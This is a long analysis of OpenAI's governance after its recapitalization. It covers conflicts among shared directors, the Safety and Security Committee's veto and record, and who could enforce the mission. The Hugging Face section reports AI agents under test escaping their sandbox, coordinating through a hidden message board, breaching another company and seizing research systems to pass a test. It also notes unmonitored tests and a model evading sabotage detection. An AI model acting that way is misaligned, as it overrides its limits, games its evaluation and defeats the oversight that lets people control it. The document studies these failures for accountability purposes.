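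Recusal alone would not work. By default, a quorum of an eleven-member board is six, and a decision requires a majority of those present. If four shared directors attended to make up the quorum but did not vote, Kolter and Christiano would have only two of the four votes needed. Unless the Foundation's own rules set a lower quorum, the full board, which the shared directors control, has to give the two men a committee's authority or adopt what they recommend.

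### Five decisions

The table shows how many directors could vote on five decisions if everyone with a conflict stood aside. It assumes that a shared director is conflicted whenever the two corporations' interests clearly diverge, which is the stricter reading of section 144.

| Decision | Do the duties diverge? | Company directors who could vote | Foundation directors who could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
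| Delay a risky model | Not on paper | All nine, except any with a personal stake | All eleven, except any with a personal stake |
| Sign a large supply contract | Sometimes | All with no stake in the supplier | No vote needed |
| Approve new voting stock | Yes | None | Kolter and Christiano |
| Settle free services for the Foundation | Yes | None | Kolter and Christiano |
| Remove a company director | Somewhat | No vote | Ten for one director, two for the whole board |

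Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help hackers attack a power grid, and a three-month delay would cost OpenAI Group a large part of a year's growth. A Foundation director has to ask what serves the mission. Under the mission-only rule, a company director has to ask the same thing, and neither may count the lost sales as a loss to investors. The attorneys general did more to remove the conflict for this decision than for any other.

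Even directors who own no stock face some financial pressure. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises steeply, and *Not for Private Gain* raised the concern that this would bias the Foundation toward speed. A Foundation director might sincerely believe that a larger endowment serves humanity. The directors could also avoid the mission-only rule by treating the delay as a commercial question about the launch schedule, which would make the stockholders' interests relevant again.

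**Signing a large supply contract.** In the 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, according to Fortune. A company director has to consider whether such a contract is a good use of the company's money and how it affects the mission and other people. The Foundation has no vote on the contract, because buying services is not one of the six actions that need its approval.

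The two duties usually require the same thing here, since neither corporation gains if the company overpays, but they can differ on how much the company should commit to spend. A company that has promised a supplier $250 billion has to earn or raise that money, which could make it harder to slow down later. Company directors may give that danger little weight. As Foundation directors, the same people should ask whether it is a reason to change the company's board.

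Microsoft has no director at OpenAI Group, and its stake is below the one-third minimum at which section 144 can treat a minority holder as controlling. All nine directors could therefore vote on an Azure contract, except any with a personal interest in Microsoft. Sam Altman owns a large stake in the energy company Helion, so a contract with Helion would leave eight disinterested directors, five of whom would have to approve it.

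**Approving new voting stock.** An investor might offer $50 billion for stock that carries votes for directors, or $45 billion for the same stock without votes. A company director has to take the extra $5 billion seriously. A Foundation director has to ask whether the votes would weaken the Foundation's ability to protect the mission. For that director, the extra money justifies the votes only if it would help the mission more than the votes would harm it. A shared director could reasonably vote yes in one role and no in the other.

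The Foundation must approve such stock in writing, and it could leave the decision to Kolter and Christiano. If the terms materially reduced its Class N rights, it would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. At the company, the nine conflicted directors would have to vote anyway, because nobody else can authorize the stock. If a stockholder sued, the directors might have to prove that the terms were fair.

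**Free services.** Under paragraph 13 of the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the company spent $100 million on services the Foundation asked for, the Foundation would bear about $22 million of that through its shares, assuming a stake of around 22%. The other stockholders would bear the remaining $78 million or so.

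The duties differ most clearly here. A Foundation director should ask for everything the mission reasonably requires, while a company director should resist providing more than the agreement requires, at least where the expense doesn't serve the company's own version of the mission. If the two corporations cannot agree, the Foundation's board decides under paragraph 13. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

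This clause would give an assertive Foundation a lot of power, but the present boards may never have a disagreement for it to settle. The nine people who decide what the Foundation requests also know what the company would prefer to provide, and they could adjust a request before anyone makes it. If the Foundation has asked for too little, its shared directors have failed it, even if they never voted against it. OpenAI has not published the services agreement. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain rated compliance with paragraph 13 "potentially noncompliant" because the Foundation appeared to have no staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

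The Foundation's board can vote on its own to remove a company director, and its duty is to ask whether the removal would serve the mission. The other stockholders have a separate, limited power to remove directors. Company directors have no vote on removal, because Delaware law gives that power to stockholders. A shared director may still be influenced by their role on the company's board, for example when a fellow company director is excellent at raising money but pays little attention to safety.

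The Foundation's power to remove the company's board is weakest when the board as a whole has failed. If the Foundation were considering removing one shared director, that director would have an obvious personal interest and should stand aside, but the other ten Foundation directors could vote. If it were considering replacing the whole board, nine of its eleven directors would be judging themselves, and only Kolter and Christiano would have no seat at stake.

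### Training and legal advice

The attorneys general responded to these divided duties mainly by requiring training. Under paragraph 21 of the California memorandum, the Foundation must require its shared directors to take an annual course on the duties they owe to each corporation. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the course with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance. Kolter and Christiano do not have to take it.

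The purpose stated in paragraph 21 is to ensure that shared directors' "duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests." This describes their duty to the Foundation well, but it is incomplete for the company, because outside safety and security, section 365 requires company directors to take stockholders' private interests into account. A course that taught only the paragraph 21 description would leave directors misinformed about their duty to the company, so the lawyers presumably teach more.

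The choice of teacher is awkward because the compliance officer works for the company that the students are supposed to oversee for the Foundation. This probably does little harm in basic instruction, since the law is the same whoever explains it and the outside lawyers can correct a one-sided account. But the memorandum does not specify who chooses those lawyers or whether they also advise OpenAI Group on other matters.

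An annual course can teach a director that a conflict exists, but not what to do when the company proposes a particular stock issue. In 2025, Not for Private Gain had hoped the training would focus on managing dual loyalties in practice. By September 2026, it had found no public confirmation that any training had taken place, though it had not expected such confirmation and presumed that OpenAI had complied.

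Legal advice on individual decisions matters more than the course does. In its September 2026 review, Not for Private Gain asked whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel, and OpenAI has not publicly identified any. Renny Hwang, who signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit, was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company. Corporate groups often share lawyers, and he signed a day before the recapitalization, so his signature does not prove that the Foundation lacks separate advice now.

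The Foundation could ask to use the company's lawyers as part of the free services the company provides. Those lawyers could handle a grant agreement or a tax filing, but they could not properly advise the Foundation on how much free service to demand from their own employer, or on whether to dismiss the board that the company's managers answer to. Kolter and Christiano would need separate counsel most of all, since any committee they formed would exist because their colleagues had a conflict of interest. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to provide separate counsel.

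## The Safety and Security Committee and its record

On most subjects, the same people direct OpenAI Group and oversee it for the Foundation. The main exception is safety, which the Foundation oversees through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC can stop the company from releasing a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

The separation is incomplete because most of the committee's members are shared directors. The committee also works in confidence. The little outsiders know about its decisions comes mostly from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from a few sentences OpenAI published after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

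### From an advisory group to a veto

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor as chair and Sam Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to make safety recommendations, and the full board would decide what to do with them. Altman was in effect helping to advise the board on whether managers who reported to him were careful enough about safety. When Kolter joined in August, OpenAI still listed Taylor and Altman as members.

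The board reorganized the committee the following month. Altman and Taylor left, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. In *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board that can stop its model*, Peters quoted OpenAI as saying the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board." That wording left unclear whether the committee could insist on a delay that the other directors opposed.

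The California Attorney General's memorandum is clearer. Under paragraph 11, the committee itself can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release." OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. Because the company writes and applies this policy, the committee would have little independent power if it could only enforce the policy.

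*The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements did make those powers harder to withdraw quietly, because the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. But paragraph 11 does not require the attorney general's consent or set a minimum notice period. The shared directors hold nine of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, so they could narrow the committee's powers and presumably replace its members.

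### Three shared directors out of five

The committee had four members when the recapitalization closed: Kolter and three shared directors, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who sits only on the Foundation's board, to the committee. If nobody else has joined or left, shared directors now make up three of its five members.

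If the committee decides by majority vote, Christiano's arrival makes a delay easier to pass. Kolter used to need the support of two shared directors, but he and Christiano now need only one. The three shared directors can still outvote them, but only if all three agree.

A delay could also affect the shared directors differently. D'Angelo's company, Quora, could lose business if a new model arrives late, but *Not for Private Gain* listed no commercial ties for Seligman or Nakasone. Kolter and Christiano could therefore form a majority without relying on anyone with a known business interest in OpenAI's growth. On paper, the mission-only rule also gives Nakasone and Seligman the same duty in both roles on safety matters.

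### What the company has to submit for approval

Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right requires the company to come to the committee before it acts, while a power to halt releases depends on the committee noticing a problem and stepping in. The Foundation and OpenAI Group were to create the approval right in a contract. Its scope depends on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution.

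The memorandum quotes one clause of the resolution, which puts the committee in charge of reviewing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment." Development includes training and internal testing, so the committee's authority begins well before a launch. But the approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," and OpenAI has not described that practice. If the committee used to review only major launches, the company could argue that nothing else needs approval.

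Kolter takes a broad view of the committee's subject. In his interview with O'Brien, he mentioned cyberattacks, biological weapons, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. The committee could take an interest in all of these without having to approve every decision about them, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions need the committee's approval. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract. The group also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed in February 2026.

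California's attorney general is better able to check, because paragraph 9 entitles his office to a copy of the contract and any material amendment. Not for Private Gain could only rate OpenAI "presumed compliant" with the paragraph, noting that OpenAI had not disclosed anything about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

### Kolter's and Taylor's testimony

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript quoted by Not for Private Gain. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial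 live for The Verge, also reported his testimony about formal delays.

This is the best available evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company puts in front of it. By then, the committee had held its power to delay releases for about 20 months. If it decided by majority vote, at least two of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman must have supported each formal request. If either request came after the recapitalization, shared directors chose to slow down a company they also directed.

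The significance of the two delays is hard to judge because OpenAI has not released details such as which models they affected, how long they lasted and what the company changed as a result. A two-month delay that let a competitor release first would be a serious use of the committee's authority, while a two-day wait for a test to finish would have little effect on the company.

The company's lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Its managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for things they were willing to give. Kolter spoke of requesting delays in court and in his interview, while the memorandum lets the committee "require" them. The difference would matter if managers resisted a delay they thought mistaken and very expensive, but there is no public example of the committee seeking one.

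Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety." Not for Private Gain thought his testimony showed a worrying gap between what OpenAI had promised the attorneys general and how its leaders saw the Foundation.

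The criticism is partly fair. The question was about research, and nobody expects the Foundation to run its own laboratory. The company's engineers also have to do most of the safety work, whoever supervises them. But the attorneys general relied on the Foundation to check that work, and Taylor left this out of the description that Not for Private Gain quotes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, worked together without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for ways to pass their test. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. California's attorney general announced an investigation in early September.

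The incident was the first serious public test of the committee's oversight. The table shows a timeline from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and details collected by Not for Private Gain, alongside what is publicly known about the committee's role.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | None |
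| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it is not required | None |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes testing | None |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses it | Gets regular briefings on new controls |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report | Oversees the company's review |
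| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings | Not mentioned in the company's summary |

The committee probably did not know about the early warnings. According to OpenAI, even the leaders who handled the 5 July security incident did not know that the agents had built themselves a message board, although another team had seen signs of it in late May. Kolter's right to information would not have helped, because it covers only what the company tells its own directors.

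OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when employees must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The changes in its August summary do not include a rule about when to alert the committee.

In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the strict new controls and their impact. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee." On 28 July OpenAI added that, once the review was complete, it would go over the matter with the committee and with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses risks under the Preparedness Framework.

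None of these statements explains what the oversight involved. The committee may have chosen the advisers, questioned employees and demanded changes, or it may only have listened to presentations. OpenAI was more open about METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that examined the agents' behavior. It announced in advance that they would publish the terms and scope of their engagement along with their findings.

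The committee's position was awkward because three of its four members at the time were also directors of OpenAI Group, responsible for supervising the managers whose decisions were under review. A thorough investigation might have found that the company's board had asked too few questions about internal testing. Christiano would not have had this problem, but he joined two weeks after OpenAI published its findings.

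The job of the committee's four part-time directors is roughly to check that the company has sensible rules and follows them. They could not reasonably be expected to notice agents misbehaving on a test server. OpenAI had systems that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the incident. It later concluded that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This gap was visible at the directors' level, since even a director with no technical training could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring. There is no public record of whether anyone did.

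The committee's habit of mostly reviewing launches may also have kept it from examining the model mainly responsible for the break-in, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. All the interventions that Kolter described to the court concerned models on their way to release. The 2024 resolution also covers development, so the committee had the authority to examine models earlier if it wanted to.

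### The release of Astra

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, while it investigated the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused part of the training of its upcoming models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

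On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. The company still judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, eight days after publishing its findings on Hugging Face.

Paragraph 11 exists for decisions like this one, where the company had concluded that its own framework permitted the release but the committee could still require more. The evidence was mixed. In a test modeled on the incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could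 sometimes escape detection. A cautious committee might have approved the release because Astra behaved better, or delayed it because OpenAI had just suffered an incident that better monitoring could have stopped.

The three posts do not mention the committee. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee examines important models before their release, so it probably reviewed this one. It may also have asked for the August pause, which OpenAI presented as the company's decision. If so, OpenAI passed up a chance to show that the Foundation's oversight works.

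The committee's judgment mattered more than usual because the company had no finished standard for a model this dangerous. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when it gave Astra that rating. The company was therefore choosing safeguards as the need arose. In August it promised an update. The existing text dated from April 2025, before the recapitalization, and did not reflect the committee's power to halt a release.

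Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported another complaint about Astra, from the watchdog group the Midas Project. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without giving it a risk tier for loss of human control, which one of the company's published policies required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Either way, the committee could have asked for that assessment before the release, since Kolter testified that it often asked for more data.

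### Part-time directors and the company's staff

The committee's members serve part-time. Kolter, for example, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's notes from the trial. The committee presumably depends on these people for most of the tests and data it reviews, and they report to the managers whose plans the committee might delay.

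Because of this dependence, changes inside the company matter to the committee. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, ending with the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of two earlier ones, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced days before the break-in that he was leaving. Even if a reorganization doesn't change the total amount of safety work, the committee can lose people who knew which questions to ask.

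Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation a right to staff and services from the company at no charge. The Foundation could use this right to get the committee several full-time analysts and access to unreleased models. Ten analysts at $1 million each would cost the company $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

Analysts on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they might hesitate to criticize managers they would later work for again. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own analysts. It can afford to, since it announced plans in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

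The Foundation has so far hired mainly for grantmaking. It hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who leads the Foundation's AI resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences work. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer told jurors in his closing argument that the Foundation had hired nobody until a month before the trial.

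The Foundation still had no known oversight staff and no chief executive when Not for Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026. A chief executive who did not also work at the company could have hired staff for the committee and pressed the company between meetings to answer the committee's questions.

The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. This overstates paragraph 13, which does not set a number of employees or require the Foundation to request any. If the committee has no staff, the reason may be that the company never received a request.

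When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said that the committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI." Taylor said that Christiano's technical judgment and government experience would strengthen the committee's work. Christiano said that rapid progress in AI had made the committee's responsibility "more important and more challenging than ever." The announcement did not mention any staff to help with the committee's work.

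Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, citing Kolter's testimony, but judged the lack of resources more harshly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was among those who signed the review. In November 2025 he had told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic," particularly if the committee could hire staff.

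## Who can act if the shared directors fail in their duties

Nobody outside the Foundation's board can vote the nine shared directors off it, so if they neglect their duties, someone else has to sue them or the corporations they direct. The table lists who could sue.

| Who could sue | What they could enforce | Against whom | Likely court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | The California memorandum and charity law | The Foundation and, under charity law, its directors | San Francisco Superior Court |
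| Delaware's attorney general | Foundation directors' duties | The Foundation and its directors | Delaware Court of Chancery |
| Stockholders with a large enough holding | The duty to balance profit, the mission and other interests | OpenAI Group's directors | Delaware Court of Chancery |
| A dissenting Foundation director | Foundation directors' duties | The other directors | Delaware Court of Chancery |
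| A donor | The terms of a gift | The Foundation | Depends on the claim |
| Other members of the public | Neither board's duties | Nobody | None |

### What California's attorney general can enforce

California's charity law lets the attorney general supervise charities chartered in other states if they do business or hold assets in California. The attorney general could also sue under the memorandum, because it is an agreement between the office and the Foundation. Paragraph 24 sends disputes about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides have consented to that court's jurisdiction. OpenAI had earlier reserved its arguments about how far California's authority extends, but it could hardly use them to keep such a dispute out of that court.

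Only the Foundation signed the memorandum, although many of the promises in it concern OpenAI Group, such as the promise of a board with an independent majority. If the company broke one of these promises, the state would most naturally sue the Foundation and ask the court to make the Foundation use its power over the company's board. The memorandum sets no fines and has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone.

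Paragraph 18 requires members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group to be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The Foundation has not promised meetings with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and paragraph 18 does not require the Mission & Strategy Committee to include Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, the two Foundation-only directors.

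The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general cannot veto any of these. If he objects, he has to persuade the Foundation's directors or ask a court for an injunction before they act. Three weeks is little time to examine the sale of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars; Delaware's review of the recapitalization took a year. But under the California Attorney General's memorandum, a notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts, so the office can gain time by pointing out what is missing.

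Under paragraph 20, the attorney general may hire outside experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense. The costs must be reasonable, but there is no dollar cap. This right is valuable to a public office facing a large company's bankers and lawyers. It covers only these transactions, so the state would have to pay for its own experts to examine whether the SSC was doing its job.

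Neither state has a say in who becomes a director. Appointments and removals do not trigger the 21-day notice, and the Foundation could fill a vacancy with someone the attorney general considered badly conflicted, as long as it met the conditions on independence and separation. He could argue afterward that the appointment breached the Foundation directors' duty to the mission, but a court would probably be reluctant to second-guess the choice.

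Attorneys general have occasionally stopped a charity from doing what it wanted with a company it controlled. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the chocolate maker, and Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block a sale. The trustees abandoned the plan, and many of them left within months. But that dispute concerned one large, public transaction. An attorney general would have no comparable moment to intervene if a board asked too few questions about safety for several years.

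California could also try to reopen the 2025 agreement. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to do this in May, citing new evidence from Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI. Bonta's promise in the memorandum not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so evidence that OpenAI hid such facts before October 2025 would help the coalition's case. Evidence about later conduct, such as the Cerebras contract signed two months after the memorandum, would fit better in a new claim that directors had breached their duties. Either way, a court would hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had put in another $122 billion.

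### Delaware's position

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, can sue the Foundation's directors in the Court of Chancery. She also secured advance notice of major governance changes, according to State AG Report.

Before the recapitalization, an article in Tech Policy Press pointed out that both attorneys general could sue the nonprofit to make it run OpenAI's business for the mission. Shared directors now act for OpenAI Group when they approve a budget or a product, so a state would have to make a less direct case. It would have to show that they failed as Foundation directors, for example by leaving a reckless company board in place.

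The article also argued that the mission needed an independent enforcer with resources and the right incentives, and suggested either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. The states did not create a commission. Both attorneys general are elected and have many other responsibilities, and their successors may take less interest in the Foundation's board.

### Suits by stockholders

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's outstanding shares may sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

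At OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of its stock was worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and some of the other large investors can each meet that threshold alone, but most employees could not meet it even by pooling their shares with hundreds of colleagues. If the company listed on a stock market at the same valuation, the requirement would fall to $2 million of stock. Many pension funds and some of OpenAI's wealthier critics could then own enough stock to sue.

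A stockholder can sue on a company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The stockholder must generally have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, so someone who bought shares in 2027 could not bring such a suit over the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and might have to wait for something else to go wrong. The stockholder must also ask the board to act first, or explain why most of the directors could not consider the request impartially.

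The Foundation owns about 22% of OpenAI Group, which easily meets the threshold for suing. But the nine shared directors control whether it sues, and they would be the defendants. The Foundation's board could hand the decision to Kolter and Christiano, though there is no sign that it has planned for this.

Members of the public cannot use section 367 because they are not stockholders. Someone injured by an OpenAI product can sue over the injury, but not over the directors giving the mission too little weight.

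Most of the stockholders who can sue under section 367 have little reason to object if the directors favor profit over the mission. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the legal structures of leading AI companies and concluded that all of them ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interests. If that is right, stockholders are poorly suited to correct the problem because they profit from it. Investors seem at least as likely to sue because they think the board has been too generous to the mission.

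Section 367 may not cover every suit about safety. It limits claims over the balancing duty, but the mission-only rule forbids directors from balancing on safety and security issues. A stockholder who accused the directors of considering profit in a safety decision would be enforcing the company's charter rather than the balancing duty, and could argue that the 2% threshold did not apply. No court appears to have ruled on this.

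Stockholders with small holdings can also sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety.

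An investor could make a similar argument about OpenAI Group after the Hugging Face incident. The directors would respond that the SSC had been overseeing safety for two years. The SSC is a committee of a different corporation, but three of OpenAI Group's directors sit on it, so the defense would probably succeed unless records showed that the committee had ignored clear warnings. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they must prove bad faith.

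### A dissenting director

Because the Foundation's directors are also its only members, Kolter or Christiano could probably sue the others on the Foundation's behalf, much as a stockholder can sue for a company. Either would know far more than an outside plaintiff. The other nine could respond by removing the director who sued, which might end that person's right to continue the case. A court would be suspicious of a removal made for that purpose, however.

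A dissenting director could take the evidence to an attorney general instead. The state's right to sue does not depend on a seat on the board.

### Musk v. Altman and claims by donors

ProMarket (2024) asked who had the motive and the power to keep OpenAI's board faithful to its mission, and noted that Musk was claiming that role. He based his claim on being an early donor. He said he had given about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity, and that its leaders had broken the terms of those gifts.

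The federal judge in Oakland, California, let this claim go to trial, so a donor can at least get a hearing if the gift arguably came with a specific purpose. The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose, because an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal, so a higher court could still revive the case.

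Even a victory on appeal would help few other people, because OpenAI's early donors were a small group and each would have to prove what OpenAI had promised in return for the money. A donor's claim also concerns the use of a particular gift, so it is poorly suited to challenging how a shared director voted on a model release in 2026.

### The official actions of 2026

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It alleges that they violated the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community.

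In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California still has to prove these allegations.

The introduction to the complaint treats the two corporations as one "OpenAI" and blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. It does not accuse either board of a failure or mention the SSC or the memorandum. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also describes only the company's conduct. Bonta could have brought both claims against a business with no connection to a charity. These claims are easier to prove than a breach of directors' duties because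 the state does not have to establish what individual directors knew.

The case could still affect the boards. The complaint also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice in California that lets the state add people later. If the evidence showed that executives had kept tests running for commercial reasons, Bonta could ask whether the company's directors had followed the mission-only rule and what the Foundation had done about it.

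California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the most it could impose would be $200,000, but the limit could be much higher if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. A penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable money that the attorney general is supposed to protect. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid this and would probably matter more.

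Delaware's investigation is at an earlier stage. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena demands information, so by serving one Delaware has not alleged a failure by OpenAI Group or either board.

Other officials have acted. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a joint inquiry by 42 state attorneys general covers user safety, data practices and child protection. In June the Florida Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and the board members of its corporations. The subpoena doesn't accuse the shared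 directors of anything, but this definition could bring their own records within the state's requests.

The inquiries most closely related to a director's duties concern Sam Altman's investments. One is the House Oversight Committee's investigation. The *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize his business dealings before OpenAI's stock market listing. Both concern one person's financial interests and would be much the same if the Foundation and OpenAI Group shared no directors.

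In September, California and Delaware joined a group of 25 attorneys general who asked Congress to regulate the largest AI developers. According to the California Attorney General, their requests included experienced leaders who could make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization." The two states had already written much the same principle into OpenAI Group's charter through the mission-only rule. Their support for a federal law suggests that they think one company's charter is not enough, though they may just want the same rule for OpenAI's competitors.

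### How an enforcer would find out

California has better access to OpenAI than almost any other outsider, yet its Attorney General complains of being stonewalled. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Attorney General's office described the admission about 80 incidents as recent, which may mean the company's managers had not volunteered the number at their quarterly meetings. If they withheld information that paragraph 18 required, the state could also have a claim under the memorandum.

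Stockholders can demand records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. Since the amendments of March 2025, the records they can normally obtain include board minutes, papers given to directors for their decisions, and directors' questionnaires about their independence. The questionnaires could help show how OpenAI Group's board decided that directors with business ties were independent. But startups often ask employees to waive inspection rights in return for stock, and large investors may not want to antagonize a company that chooses who can invest in its next round.

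The Foundation has the same inspection rights as any other OpenAI Group stockholder, but it should rarely need them because its shared directors already receive the company's board papers. An attorney general may eventually want to know what those directors learned at OpenAI Group and whether they acted on it at the Foundation, and a shared director could not easily claim that the Foundation was uninformed.

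The public has to rely mostly on what OpenAI chooses to publish, together with testimony from lawsuits and the Foundation's annual tax return, Form 990. On the form, the charity is asked to report how many of its voting directors are independent and whether it has done business with insiders. The returns can also reveal changes that nobody announced. Fortune (2026) reviewed nine of them and found that the nonprofit had changed its mission statement on the form six times, most recently removing every reference to safety.

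### The annual report on the mission

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the first report, so there is no official account of how the shared directors handled their two roles during the first year.

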